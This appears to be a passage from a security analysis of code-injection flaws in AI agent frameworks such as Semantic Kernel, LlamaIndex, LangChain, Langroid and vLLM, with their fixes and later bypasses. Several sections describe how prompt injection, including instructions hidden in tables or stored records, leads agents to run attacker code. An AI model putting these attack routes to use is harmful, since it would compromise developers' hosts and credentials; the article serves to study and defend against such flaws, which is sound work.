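Microsoft's researchers attribute the flaw to how the framework and its tools trusted the model's output. In their reading, the model worked as designed when it turned language into a structured tool call. They draw the same lesson from a second flaw in the same post, CVE-2026-25592, which involved a file-transfer function rather than an evaluator.

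This position is convenient for a company that sells access to models, but Microsoft also wrote the framework it blames, and the evidence supports its view. The apostrophe in L'Aquila breaks the template even when a user asks about the city in good faith and the model passes the name on correctly. The route in the March entry doesn't involve a model, and the evaluator is just as dangerous there. The tool formally required only that a city be a string, so the hostile text met the requirement.

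A better model might well refuse more often when a "city" looks like program code, and Microsoft does recommend instructions and content filters that look for malicious intent. But it also says that a model is not a security boundary, and advises defenders to watch the host as well. The framework is also the better place to fix the flaw, because a change there protects every agent that installs the new version, whichever model it uses, and developers do not have to redesign anything.

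### "Avoid using InMemoryVectorStore for production"

The advisory's workaround for those who could not upgrade was to avoid the in-memory store in production. The advice is sound, but it implies that the store was never meant for production, and Microsoft had not said so in its documentation. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Using the In-Memory connector (Preview)* recommended the store for prototypes "or where high-speed in-memory operations are required", and speed is a reason to use a store in production. The page warned of changes that might break existing code, but not that the store executes its filters.

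In Microsoft's defence, the page labelled the store a preview. An in-memory store is empty after a restart until the application reloads its records, so it is an unlikely choice for a large service. The complete example in the redesign announcement uses an in-memory collection, but its search tool takes only the standard arguments, so a developer who copied it unchanged would not have been exposed.

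These points concern how many production systems used the store, but a prototype can also be attacked. It often runs on a developer's computer, alongside source code, passwords and access keys. If it reads web pages or shared documents, an outsider can supply part of its input, and the workaround does not protect the developer.

The word "default" matters more here than "production", because a framework's defaults apply to every developer who doesn't choose otherwise, and most of them will never learn there was a choice. The in-memory store is a natural place to start because it needs no database, and the default filter function applies whenever the developer supplies no other. Developers who accepted both ended up running eval() on input from the model without having written eval() themselves. If this behaviour had been off by default, those who wanted it could have enabled it with a line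 of code. Frameworks usually justify permissive defaults by convenience, but a default function that passed the city along as data would have been just as easy to use.

### Looking for attacks after the fact

It is unclear how many deployments were exposed. Microsoft mentions that Semantic Kernel has more than 27,000 stars on GitHub, but stars don't count installations. Estimating the number of exposed agents would require knowing how many run the Python version, how many of those use the in-memory store, how many have an added search argument, and how many accept text from outsiders. Microsoft publishes none of these figures.

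The records contain no sign that anyone exploited the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added its assessment to MITRE's record on 20 February, the day after publication, and entered "none" under exploitation. Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited in March and considered exploitation unlikely. Both judgements predate the May post, which gave attackers a detailed account of a working method. In May, OpenCVE still listed the estimated probability of exploitation as below 1% and noted that the flaw was not on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

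This is less reassuring than it looks, because an attack would have been easy to miss. The hostile text arrives as an ordinary chat message or document, and the code runs inside the agent's normal process. Microsoft therefore advises operators to search the host's own logs for signs of what an attacker would do next, such as starting a command shell from the agent's process, opening unexpected network connections or setting up code to survive a restart. The search should cover the whole period when a vulnerable version was installed. For an agent that adopted release 1.34 when Microsoft announced it and upgraded on the day of the fix, that is about seven and a half months. Operators who find something suspicious should treat the host as compromised and replace every password and access key the agent could reach.

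Microsoft's sample searches cover much less. They look back 30 days, so on the day of the post they reached only to early April, eight weeks after the fix. They also select only processes whose folder or command line contains "semantic kernel", so they may miss an agent started as an ordinary Python script under another name. An operator who had upgraded promptly would have to rewrite the searches and would need logs going back to the previous summer.

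## Other reported cases, by the route the text takes

In Semantic Kernel, the text that became code was a city name that the framework pasted into a condition as a value. In other frameworks, outside text has reached an evaluator by other routes. The route determines who can supply the text, whether a language model has to pass it on, and what a fix has to change. In the cases below, the evaluator receives a field name, a value from a database query, an expression that a model wrote, a value that a database returned, or an argument that the software is still parsing from the model's reply.

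The advisories run from April 2023 to March 2026 and cover software in Python and Java.

### The name of a field

Spring AI is a Java framework for building applications on language models. Its SimpleVectorStore is a small vector store that needs no separate database. Each filter has a key, a comparison and a value, such as city, equals and Paris. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026), an advisory of 26 March, reports that an attacker who supplies the key can run arbitrary code. The store evaluates filters with the Spring Expression Language (SpEL), which, like Python, can create objects and call methods. OSV, an open database of flaws in open-source packages, lists a severity of 9.8 in *CVE-2026-22738* (2026).

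The flaw affects only applications that pass a user's input to the store as a key. Most applications fix the field and let the user choose the value, but a search form with a menu for "search by city" or "search by name" may send the chosen field name to the server, and a visitor can change what the browser sends. The equivalent in an agent is a tool with one argument for the field and another for the value. Spring does not mention models, but the store would handle a key from a tool call the same way as one from a form.

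Field names are easier to defend than values because the developer defined the fields, so the framework can check the key against a short list and reject everything else. Nobody can list every hotel name or search phrase in advance. Spring attributes the flaw to a key that the store did not escape, and fixed it in versions 1.0.5 and 1.1.4. Escaping can also work, but unlike a list of fields, it depends on the evaluator's syntax.

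Neither SimpleVectorStore nor Semantic Kernel's in-memory collection passes its filters to a separate database engine, so the framework has to evaluate them itself. In both cases the developers used a general-purpose evaluator. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with a framework's simplest store.

### A value inside a query

MindsDB is a platform that lets users query many data sources, including vector databases, in SQL. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, published eleven flaws in it on 12 September 2024. Six involve eval(), and three of those concern vector databases. *Eval on query parameters allows arbitrary code execution in Weaviate integration* (HiddenLayer, 2024) describes the first. When a user searches a Weaviate database with a condition on the embeddings column, MindsDB passes the condition's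 value to eval() if it is text. It does the same with an embedding in an UPDATE statement, which is the second flaw, and with the metadata in an INSERT statement for ChromaDB, which is the third.

The developers apparently wanted eval() to convert text into data, for example to turn an embedding written as `'[0.1, 0.2]'` into a list of two numbers. But eval() does this by running the text as Python, so it will run any other Python as well.

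The UPDATE code also shows how eval() can undo a working protection. MindsDB first parses the SQL statement and identifies the value as a constant, which separates data from instructions as a parameterised query would. It then passes the constant to eval(), which runs it as Python code. A reviewer who checked only for SQL injection would miss this flaw.

Using a full database engine protected agents on Semantic Kernel from the filter flaw, but it did not protect MindsDB from the UPDATE flaw. MindsDB runs eval() before the query reaches the database, in a class that eight integrations inherit from, including those for Pinecone, Milvus and Qdrant.

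The same code catches every error that eval() raises and continues with the original text. This lets it accept ordinary strings that aren't valid Python, but it also hides the eval() errors from an attacker's failed attempts, so an operator who searches the logs for syntax errors may miss them.

No model takes part in any of these attacks. The attacker needs an account on the MindsDB server and writes the query directly, which is why HiddenLayer scores the flaws at 8.8, a point below Spring's. If an agent wrote the SQL, a prompt injection could presumably supply the value, but HiddenLayer did not test that. The Weaviate flaw affects versions from 23.10.3.0 up to 24.7.4.1. The version numbers appear to be dates, which would mean the flaw was present for about nine months. GitLab's *CVE-2024-45846* (2024), an entry in the advisory database for its scanning tools, links to the change in MindsDB's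 code.

### An expression that the model writes

In other components the model writes the whole expression. An early example is LangChain's LLMMathChain. Because language models make mistakes in arithmetic, it asked the model to turn a question into Python and then ran the code. For "What is 15 percent of 240?" the model might write `0.15 * 240`. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (5 April 2023) reports that a prompt injection could make the component run arbitrary code through exec(), the Python function that runs whole programs. LLMMathChain is the mathematics component in MITRE's list of code injection examples.

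GitLab's description covers versions through 0.0.131, but Safety, a company that curates its own list of Python vulnerabilities, names 0.0.142 as the version with the fix. It is safest to treat versions between the two as vulnerable. A calculator needs only numbers, a few operators and perhaps some mathematical functions, so LLMMathChain, like MindsDB, used an evaluator far more powerful than the task required.

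Questions about tables are harder to restrict. LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to a developer's data, offers PandasQueryEngine, which takes a pandas data frame and a question, asks the model for pandas code that answers the question, and runs the code. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023) lists arbitrary code execution through this engine with a severity of 9.8 and gives 0.9.14 as the fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-397* (2026) describes a later flaw as a bypass of that fix.

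By 2024 the engine ran the model's code through two functions named safe_eval and safe_exec. HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) examined the nine libraries that the checker permits. Math, time and datetime are part of Python itself, and the other six are third-party libraries. One of these is pandas, which can read and write files on the host and load pickle files, a Python storage format that can run code while it loads. The checker accepts these calls because pandas is on the list. An allowlist of libraries therefore gives a much weaker guarantee than an allowlist of functions, since it admits every function in a library, including those the list's author never considered.

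HiddenLayer also described how an outsider could exploit this through indirect prompt injection, without access to the chat. The engine shows the model the first rows of the table so that the model knows which columns exist. An attacker who prepares the table can hide an instruction in it, and a user who downloads the table and asks an innocent question about it sets off the attack.

LanceDocChatAgent, part of the Python multi-agent framework Langroid, answers questions about documents in a vector store. Some questions, such as the average price of hotels in Paris, require a calculation on the retrieved records. The agent's query plan therefore has a field called `dataframe_calc`, which, judging by its name, holds a calculation such as `df['price'].mean()`. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1531* (2026), this field reaches what the advisory calls "pandas eval()", and an attacker may be able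 to use it to run commands on the host.

The OSV entry dates from July 2026 but is a new import of an older advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) dates to 20 May 2025. Langroid 0.53.15 sanitises the input by default to stop "the most common attack vectors" and adds warnings to the documentation. It also changes a sibling component, TableChatAgent, which had the same weakness, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025). The maintainers did not promise to stop every attack, and a later advisory carried by OffSeq names the same source file.

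CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (February 2025) reported that anyone with access to the chat prompt of PandasAI, a library for asking questions about data, could get their input interpreted as code. SinaptikAI, which develops the library, responded by adding new security settings.

Copying may partly explain why the flaw recurs. In the LlamaIndex code that HiddenLayer reprints, a comment cites LangChain's tool for running Python as the inspiration for the engine's code. Users of the LangChain tool expect it to run Python because that is its purpose, but users of another team's software that borrows the technique may not.

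### A value that the database returns

In LangChain's VectorSQLDatabaseChain, the dangerous text comes from the results of a query, whereas in the earlier cases it was going into a query or a calculation. The component answers questions from a database that supports both SQL and vector search, and the model writes the query. GitLab's *CVE-2024-21513* (2024) explains that when the component retrieves the results, it tries to call eval() on all the values.

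This again looks like an attempt to convert text into data, and it would cause odd results even without an attacker. A bar named "24/7" in the database would reach the model as roughly 3.43, because Python reads the name as a division. "L'Aquila" would probably stay unchanged, since it is not valid Python and the word "attempt" suggests that the component keeps the original text when evaluation fails.

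GitLab says that the attacker must be able to influence the prompt. Someone who influences a SQL query through the prompt can also influence its results, because a query can return text written in the query itself as well as text stored in a table. Checking that the query is read-only would not prevent this.

A second possibility follows from GitLab's description, although GitLab does not discuss it. If the component evaluates every value, it also evaluates text that somebody stored earlier, such as a hotel description submitted through a website months before. The attacker then doesn't need to contact the agent or persuade the model, which only has to write an ordinary query that retrieves the record. A detector that looks for instructions aimed at a model might miss the attack because the text would be Python code.

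Version 0.0.21 of langchain-experimental fixed the flaw, and GitLab published its entry on 15 July 2024. The flaw has a score of 8.5, and the attack is rated highly complex.

### The tool call itself

An agent framework normally receives a tool call with its arguments already separated and labelled, because another program has extracted them from the model's output. vLLM, widely used server software for running language models, does this with parsers written for particular model families. Its parser for Qwen3-Coder used eval() to convert arguments to the right type.

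OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists three conditions for reaching the evaluator: the operator has enabled tool calling, the operator has selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the tool's description leaves the argument's type undefined or gives one the parser does not recognise. The parser can keep the text as it is if a tool declares that `city` is a string, but when the type is missing it has to guess whether "200" is a number or a string, and it did so by evaluating the text as Python.

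The attacker must also get the model to pass the code as an argument to a tool call. But an attacker who can log in to the server writes the request, which usually includes the tool descriptions, and could probably leave out the type on purpose. An operator who declares every type in their own tools is therefore still exposed if other people can send requests to the same server.

The hostile text runs earlier here than on any other route. The parser evaluates the argument before the agent framework receives the tool call, so neither a node allowlist in the framework nor human approval of each call can prevent the code from running. If the model server and the agent are on separate machines, the code runs on the model server. That server may serve many agents, and an attacker who controls it could presumably read or alter what the model sends to all of them.

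The vLLM flaw existed only in versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 and was fixed in 0.10.1.1. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the advisory to 21 August 2025. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the impact as important rather than critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That reasoning holds for a server shared by a small team, but it is weaker where anyone can open an account or where an application with a valid login forwards messages from strangers.

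### The cases side by side

The table lists the cases in the order in which they appear above. The dates are those of the advisories.

| Component | What reaches the evaluator | Evaluator | Who controls the text | Must a model take part? | Fix | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, SimpleVectorStore (CVE-2026-22738) | The field name in a filter | Spring Expression Language | A user whose input the application uses as a field name | No | 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 | March 2026 |
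| MindsDB, vector database integrations (CVE-2024-45846, 45847, 45848) | A value in a query | Python eval() | A user with an account | No | Code change; flaw present up to 24.7.4.1 | September 2024 |
| LangChain, LLMMathChain (CVE-2023-29374) | A calculation | Python exec() | Anyone who can influence the prompt | Yes | 0.0.142 | April 2023 |
| LlamaIndex, PandasQueryEngine (CVE-2023-39662) | Code that queries a table | Python exec() and eval() | Anyone who can influence the prompt or the table | Yes | 0.9.14, later bypassed | August 2023 |
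| Langroid, LanceDocChatAgent (CVE-2025-46725) | A calculation over search results | "pandas eval()" | Anyone who can influence the query plan | Yes, in normal use | 0.53.15 | May 2025 |
| LangChain, VectorSQLDatabaseChain (CVE-2024-21513) | Values that the database returns | Python eval() | Anyone who can influence the prompt, and perhaps the stored data | Yes, to write the query | 0.0.21 | July 2024 |
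| vLLM, Qwen3-Coder parser (CVE-2025-9141) | An argument in a tool call | Python eval() | A user with access to the server | Yes | 0.10.1.1 | August 2025 |

The Spring AI and MindsDB cases are ordinary injection flaws in software that people happen to use for AI. An attacker can exploit them without a model, so a model that reliably refused to copy hostile text would not have stopped the attacker.

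The cases in the table also differ in what the evaluator was used for, which is a good guide to how easily it can be removed. MindsDB, VectorSQLDatabaseChain and the vLLM parser used eval() only to convert text into data, and a parser for a data format such as JSON could have done this without running any code. Spring AI needed to test a condition, which a small filter language can do. LlamaIndex and Langroid needed to compute answers to questions that nobody could list in advance. A safe replacement there would lose real functionality, which is probably why both kept their evaluators and added checks.

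The severity scores are a less useful guide. A successful attacker can run arbitrary code in every one of these cases, so the scores differ mainly because of assumptions about how people deploy the software. GitLab lists 9.8 for PandasQueryEngine, assuming an attacker who works over a network and needs no help from a user. HiddenLayer gives its own finding in the same engine 7.8, assuming a local attack in which the victim has to load a table. Both scores are plausible, depending on whether the engine runs behind a public chat window or on an analyst's laptop.

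### A similar attack without an evaluator

On 18 June, Microsoft (2026) reported a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for its own AutoGen framework. A web page could start programs on a developer's machine if a browsing agent on that machine opened it. A script in the page connected to AutoGen Studio, which accepted connections from the same computer without authentication and launched whatever command the connection specified. Microsoft's May 2026 post on Semantic Kernel had said that the next post in its series would instead cover structurally similar flaws in widely used third-party frameworks.

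This is a different class of flaw, because AutoGen Studio ran input that was meant to be a command, rather than evaluating data as code. The model also did not have to copy the hostile text, since the browser ran the page's script directly. The affected code was never released on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, so only developers who built AutoGen Studio from source were exposed.

### Asking for code and asking for a search

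A developer who adds a city filter or turns on a tool-call parser has not accepted the risk that comes with asking a model for code and running it.

Components that have a model write the expression differ in how clearly they disclose that they run it. The first sentence of LlamaIndex's guide to PandasQueryEngine describes it as a tool that converts natural language into pandas code. The name LLMMathChain suggests arithmetic, and LanceDocChatAgent suggests a conversation about documents, so a developer could use either without learning that the framework would run what the model wrote.

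The documentation also affects how much risk a developer has accepted. An older edition of LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine* said the engine had measures to "prevent arbitrary code execution", including a ban on private methods. Developers who relied on that note knew that code would run, but had reason to believe it could do no harm. The current edition warns that the tool can execute arbitrary code on the machine running it, and advises against production use without heavy sandboxing or virtual machines. The installation instructions now add a package called llama-index-experimental.

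HiddenLayer reported the weakness in safe_eval to LlamaIndex on 6 June 2024. LlamaIndex replied the same day that its security policy exempts code in the experimental package from CVEs because the risk is already known, and that the documentation and the code carry prominent warnings. HiddenLayer published its findings on 30 August.

There is a good argument for the exemption. People normally use a CVE to find out which version to install, but no version can fix a component whose purpose is to run a model's code, and people learn to ignore alerts that never go away. However, many developers install a framework as part of another product and never see its warnings, and scanners that match installed versions against CVEs will not alert them. The names safe_eval and safe_exec also suggest a guarantee that is no longer in the current guide.

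On balance, LlamaIndex's position is defensible for the engine as now documented. LlamaIndex promises only "some level of filtering" in the current guide, so HiddenLayer's finding confirms the warning there. Under the older guide, the same finding would have been a plain vulnerability because it would have contradicted a stated promise.

An "experimental" label matters less than LlamaIndex's policy implies. VectorSQLDatabaseChain was also in an experimental package, in LangChain, and it received a CVE. That seems right, because a developer who lets users question a database has no reason to expect the answers to run as Python. GitLab's notes on the flaw make a similar distinction. A legitimate user of the component can already query the database, and the flaw adds access to the underlying operating system.

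## Fixes and the bypasses that followed

LlamaIndex eventually stopped promising that its checks on pandas code would work. Other maintainers keep the evaluator, add a check and publish a new version. Anyone can then read the check and try to bypass it, so the patch histories are evidence of whether these repairs work.

### Semantic Kernel's repair in three steps

In its May 2026 post, Microsoft presents the repair of the in-memory filter as one "comprehensive fix" with four layers: the node allowlist, the function-call allowlist, the attribute blocklist and the restriction on bare names. But the release history shows at least three separate steps.

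The first fix came in January 2026 with version 1.39.2. Its release notes, as republished by NewReleases, list only a new version number and a change that "inversed the filter logic for InMemory vector stores" (pull request #13457). Microsoft seems to have issued the release for the filter change alone, but the notes do not mention security, so a team reading them would have had no reason to upgrade quickly.

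The original validator searched for forbidden names and accepted everything else. Inverting that logic most naturally means listing what a filter may contain and rejecting the rest, so #13457 very probably replaced the blocklist with an allowlist.

The second step, in version 1.39.4, supports this reading. According to Miggo, a security company that analysed the patch (#13505), it added a set named blocked_filter_attributes and a loop that compares every attribute node in the syntax tree with that set. If a filter reads a listed attribute, the framework raises an exception. GitLab likewise links to a pull request that blocks "dangerous attribute names". Both descriptions match the third of Microsoft's layers and neither includes an allowlist, which must therefore have come from another change. (Miggo attributes the original flaw to a lack of input sanitisation, which is too simple, because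 the framework already had a validator.)

The third step is a pull request titled "Refinement of in memory vector collection filter" (#13637), listed in the project's commits on 12 March (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft raised the version number to 1.41.0 the next day. The refinement could have tightened the check or loosened it to allow harmless filters it had rejected. An AI-generated summary from Wiz, a cloud security company, mentions a blog post from the same month titled "AST-filtered eval is not a sandbox", but does not connect it to the pull request.

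| Date | Version | Change to the filter | Status in the advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1.34 | Lambda filters, checked against forbidden names | Vulnerable |
| January 2026 | 1.39.2 | "Inversed" logic, very probably an allowlist (#13457) | Vulnerable |
| 10 February 2026 | 1.39.4 | Blocked attribute names (#13505) | Fixed |
| 12–13 March 2026 | 1.41.0 | "Refinement" (#13637) | Not mentioned |

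The second row is the most informative. The official CVE record lists every version before 1.39.4 as affected, which implies that the inverted logic was insufficient. A node allowlist cannot distinguish `x.city` from the first step of an attribute chain, and version 1.39.2 seems to have used an allowlist with this gap.

The new logic may even have been weaker than the original validator in one respect. The original compared attribute names with a list of forbidden identifiers, which was too short but did contain some names. If the new logic replaced that comparison with a check on node types, attributes that version 1.39.1 had rejected would have passed until Microsoft added a new list. A team that replaces a check should run the old check's test cases against the new one.

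The advisory's version range is weaker evidence than it appears, because maintainers often mark every version before the fixed release as affected. The public proof of concept that Wiz mentions targets 1.39.0, which predates the inversion. Microsoft's release of another version within weeks to add the attribute list is better evidence.

Microsoft's post recommends 1.39.4 or later and describes four layers, but it does not say which version introduced each one. The restriction on bare names could have arrived with any of the three changes. The safer choice is 1.41.0 or later, which includes the refinement, whatever its purpose was.

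A few days after the refinement, Microsoft tightened other defaults in the same code base. On 18 March it merged a change that hardened the security defaults of the .NET version's file download plugin. It labelled the change "Breaking", which means that existing applications might stop working. On 24 March it gave the Python version's connection to Dapr, a runtime for distributed applications, a default allowlist of modules. Neither change involves filters, but both replace permissive defaults with restrictive ones, as the filter repair did.

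### Quoting the value

The four layers all examine the filter after the framework has written it, so they leave the template's trouble with apostrophes untouched.

Microsoft has repaired this too. In the current source code, the default filter function passes each value through Python's repr() before inserting it. For a string, repr() returns the text with quotation marks around it and escapes any character that would end the string early. If the text contains an apostrophe and no double quotation marks, Python chooses double quotation marks, so no escape is necessary. The filter for L'Aquila becomes:

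`lambda x: x.city == "L'Aquila"`

This is valid Python, and the search finds the hotels. An attacker's text goes into the string in the same way. If a city contains a quotation mark followed by "or True", the whole text is treated as a name and matches no hotel. Quoting therefore also stops the attack that the four layers let through, which widens a search without running any foreign code.

repr() is suitable for this job when v is a string, an integer, a Boolean or None. For these types, eval(repr(v)) returns v, and repr(v) parses to a value with no names or calls, so nothing in the text of v can change the structure of the syntax tree around it. The table shows how this works for several arguments and where it stops working.

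| Argument | Filter text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The city Paris | `x.city == 'Paris'` | Works as before |
| The city L'Aquila | `x.city == "L'Aquila"` | Now works |
| The hotel name The "L'Aquila" Inn | `x.name == 'The "L\'Aquila" Inn'` | Works, with one escaped apostrophe |
| The number 200 | `x.price == 200` | Compares numbers |
| The date 1 March 2026, as a Python date object | `x.opened == datetime.date(2026, 3, 1)` | The validator should reject it |

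The fourth row lists an ordinary improvement. A template that quotes every value turns the number 200 into the string '200', which never equals a numeric price of 200 in Python.

The last row shows the limit of repr(). For a date, it returns a function call, which the validator should reject because neither the function nor the name datetime is on its lists. Developers can define what repr() returns for their own classes, and a careless definition could insert an outsider's text without quotation marks. The comment in Microsoft's code describes the result as "a safe Python literal", yet Microsoft's function accepts a value of any type. Tool calls normally carry strings, numbers, booleans and lists of these, so these exceptions are unlikely to matter for text that a model supplies, but they could matter for a value that the developer's code has converted to a more complex type.

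Neither the notes for 1.39.2 nor the descriptions of the 1.39.4 patch mention the quoting. The source file's history dates the surrounding lines to the June 2025 redesign, but the quoting must have been added later because the vulnerable function pasted the value in unchanged. It could have been added in any of the three steps or in another commit. Operators can check their installation by calling the search function directly with the city L'Aquila. A syntax error means the framework does not quote the value.

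### What quoting leaves to the validator

Quoting protects only one slot in one template. The default function still inserts the field name unchanged. A developer normally writes that name in the tool's definition, so outsiders cannot influence it. But an application that generates its search tools from outside data, such as the column headings of an uploaded table, would be exposed in the same way as the Spring AI applications that let users supply a filter key.

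Semantic Kernel also still accepts whole filters as text. An application that lets users submit a filter string, the route in Microsoft's March entry, skips the template and its quoting, so the validator is the only protection.

Developers can also replace the default function with their own. If they copied the old template into a custom function before the fix, upgrading doesn't replace it. The new validator should block an attribute chain in such a filter, but it would allow "or True".

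The default function has another gap that quoting does not fix. When the model omits an argument, the function is supposed to filter by the developer's default value. But it checks for a default with `elif param.default_value:`, which skips False, 0 and empty strings because Python treats them as false. For example, if a developer hides archived records by giving an argument named `archived` a default of False, and the model omits that argument, the function adds no filter and the search also returns archived records. This does not execute injected code, but it drops the filter without raising an error.

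### Removing the function instead of checking its input

Microsoft repaired the second flaw in its May post, CVE-2026-25592, differently. The flaw was in SessionsPythonPlugin, which runs a model's code in a cloud sandbox. The .NET version has a helper function, DownloadFileAsync, that copies files from the sandbox to the host, and a developer had accidentally marked it as a tool for the model. One of its arguments sets the file's destination on the host. A prompt injection could make the agent create a program in the sandbox and copy it to a folder whose programs Windows starts when the user signs in.

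Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package removed the mark, so the model can no longer call the function. According to Microsoft, this change alone breaks the attack chain. The release also added a check for developers who call the function from their own code. The check converts the path to its standard form and compares it with a list of permitted folders.

An attacker might find a path that gets past the check, but removing the function from the model's tools has no equivalent bypass, because no text the model produces reaches the function. Someone could still undo the fix by marking the function as a tool again, but a test can detect this by listing the plugin's tools. A node allowlist is harder to test because its safety depends on everything the permitted nodes can do.

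Removing the tool took away no intended feature, because the model was never meant to have it. Uploads were harder to fix by removal, since the model may legitimately need to move a file into the sandbox. The upload function in both the Python and .NET versions had accepted any path on the host. Microsoft describes the new upload protections as opt-in, so developers have to turn them on.

### Langroid's sanitiser

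Langroid's TableChatAgent, which answers questions about a table, has a pandas_eval tool that evaluates expressions written by the model, such as `df['price'].mean()`. After CVE-2025-46724, version 0.53.15 put a sanitiser in front of the tool. NVD's *CVE-2026-25481*, published on 4 February 2026, describes a bypass that the maintainers fixed in version 0.59.32.

NVD calls the sanitiser a "WAF" (web application firewall), a filter that sits in front of a web application and blocks suspicious requests. The comparison fits because the evaluator behind the sanitiser was still as powerful as before, and all the protection came from what the sanitiser blocked.

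The bypass combined two faults. The first was in a function named _literal_ok(), whose name suggests that it checks whether part of an expression is a plain constant. When it met invalid input, it returned False, whereas it should have raised an UnsafeCommandError. The difference is easy to miss in a review. In simplified form, a checker with this fault contains the line:

`literal_ok(argument)`

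The line calls the check and discards the answer. Python permits this and gives no warning. The sanitiser needed either an exception inside the function or a condition around the call:

`if not literal_ok(argument): raise UnsafeCommandError`

Both versions accept every legitimate expression, so tests that use only ordinary questions would pass with either. A single test with a forbidden argument would probably have exposed the fault.

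The second fault was that the sanitiser did not restrict several double-underscore attributes that expose Python's internals. An attacker could therefore chain allowlisted data frame methods to reach Python's own eval(). According to NVD, the two faults together made the attack possible. An allowlist of methods guarantees little when the checker does not control what the expression passes to those methods or reads from their results.

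Langroid's maintainers had never promised to stop every attack, so the bypass did not contradict them. But double-underscore attributes were the easiest part of the problem for a blocklist to handle.

The advisory for the bypass came about eight and a half months after the one for the original flaw. Users had misleading information throughout that time, as a scanner that compared version numbers with CVE-2025-46724 would have listed 0.53.15 as fixed. The interval does not show how long the sanitiser resisted attack, since someone may have found the hole in the first week and kept quiet.

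GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, scored the bypass 9.4 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0. The attacker needs no account, but a user has to do something ordinary, such as ask a question about a table, for the attack to work.

### LlamaIndex's pandas code

Over several rounds of fixes, LlamaIndex restricted the code that its PandasQueryEngine runs. CVE-2024-3098, published in April 2024, describes a bypass of the first fix, version 0.9.14. The function meant to screen the model's code, safe_eval, did not fully validate method names. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.10.24.

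HiddenLayer's finding two months later differed because it used pandas itself, a permitted library. Maintainers can fix an omission such as CVE-2024-3098 by adding the missing rule, but they cannot remove pandas from the permitted libraries of an engine that exists to run pandas code.

Maintainers could instead list individual permitted pandas functions, and Langroid took roughly that approach with its methods. The list would have to include the functions that answer ordinary questions about tables and exclude every function that touches files, evaluates text or accepts another function as an argument. Pandas developers do not design its hundreds of functions and methods around this division, and some do both kinds of work, depending on their arguments. A maintainer would need to review each argument of each permitted function, and repeat the review when a new pandas version adds an argument.

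LlamaIndex's last fix was to label the engine experimental and tell developers to isolate it. This is the only one of its fixes that an attacker cannot bypass with a cleverer expression, but it protects only developers who follow the advice.

### Libraries for "safe" expressions

Given these histories, a developer may prefer an existing library to writing a checker. Several libraries evaluate expressions received as text and allow less than eval() does. They save the developer much of the work, but some have had the same flaws.

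In 2023, after CVE-2023-29374, LangChain changed its arithmetic component, LLMMathChain, to pass the model's arithmetic to numexpr instead of running it through exec(). numexpr, a Python library for fast calculations on large arrays, was meant to accept only numerical expressions, but it used Python's eval() internally to read them. It gave eval() special objects in place of the variables, and these objects recorded each addition or multiplication so that numexpr could carry out the calculation efficiently afterwards. Any other Python in the text ran during the eval() step.

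A few months later, CVE-2023-39631 reported that an attacker could run arbitrary code in LangChain 0.0.245 through numexpr's evaluate function. LangChain's developers had moved the evaluator into a dependency, where a search of their own code would no longer find it. Since version 2.8.5, numexpr by default rejects text that contains double underscores, square brackets, colons or semicolons, or reads any attribute except the real and imaginary parts of a number. The attribute rule is an allowlist, and it is stronger than the blocklist that covers the rest of the language because a numerical expression needs no other attributes.

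Two other Python libraries, asteval and simpleeval, avoid eval() by walking the syntax tree and performing each operation themselves. asteval supports a large part of the language, including loops and f-strings. Its f-string code called the string method format(), and an attacker who controlled part of the formatting instructions could use that method to read attributes that asteval would otherwise have blocked. The maintainers fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2025-24359, in version 1.0.6.

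simpleeval is smaller. Its flaw, fixed in version 1.0.5 in 2026, concerned the objects that an application gives to the expression. If one of them had a module or a dangerous function among its attributes, an expression could reach it through that object. The application's developer had supplied the object deliberately, but probably for one harmless attribute and without looking at the others.

expr-eval, a JavaScript library for mathematical expressions, shows that the problem is not specific to Python. It has a parser of its own and does not pass the text to JavaScript's eval(). An application calls its evaluate() function with an expression and, optionally, an object that holds the values of the variables. According to CERT/CC's note on CVE-2025-12735, an attacker who can influence that object can place a function in it, and the expression can then call the function. The proposed repair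 was an allowlist of functions that expressions may call.

Despite these flaws, the libraries are still safer than eval(). Each library blocks most of what an attacker could do with the full language, and one repair to a widely used library benefits every application that uses it. The risk depends mainly on what the application passes in. The 2026 simpleeval flaw requires an object through which an expression can reach a module, so it does not affect a calculator that passes in only numbers, but it may affect an agent that passes in the application's own record objects.

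### Causes that recur, and tests for them

Several of these fixes failed because filter expressions could still access some attributes. Maintainers tend to write a fix in response to a particular attack, so it covers only the attributes that attack used. A broader test can use Python's `dir()` function to list the attributes of a sample record and confirm that the validator rejects every name that is not a declared field. Most blocklists would fail this test because they accept ordinary methods, and an allowlist of fields would pass.

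A fail-open check accepts the input when something goes wrong. Examples are Langroid's discarded check result and a tree walker that ignores unfamiliar nodes. For every rule in the checker, developers need at least one test with an expression that only that rule rejects. If they delete the rule and the tests still pass, the tests do not cover it.

Rich objects led to the failures in Langroid, LlamaIndex and simpleeval. A data frame can do much more than a question about average prices requires, and the checker has to account for all of it. Converting fields to plain values solves this for filters, but not for questions about whole tables, because answering them often requires the data frame's methods.

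The trusted library is the hardest cause to notice from inside a project. numexpr evaluated text internally, and pandas has functions that do the same. A search for eval() and exec() therefore has to include the source code of every library that receives model output. It has to be repeated when dependencies are updated, because a new version can add a function that evaluates text even if the framework's own code doesn't change. Developers can reduce this risk by pinning the dependency's version, but this delays its security updates.

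### What silence is worth

A bypass proves that a fix was insufficient, but a fix with no known bypass may still be flawed, and how much confidence it deserves depends on how hard people have tried to break it.

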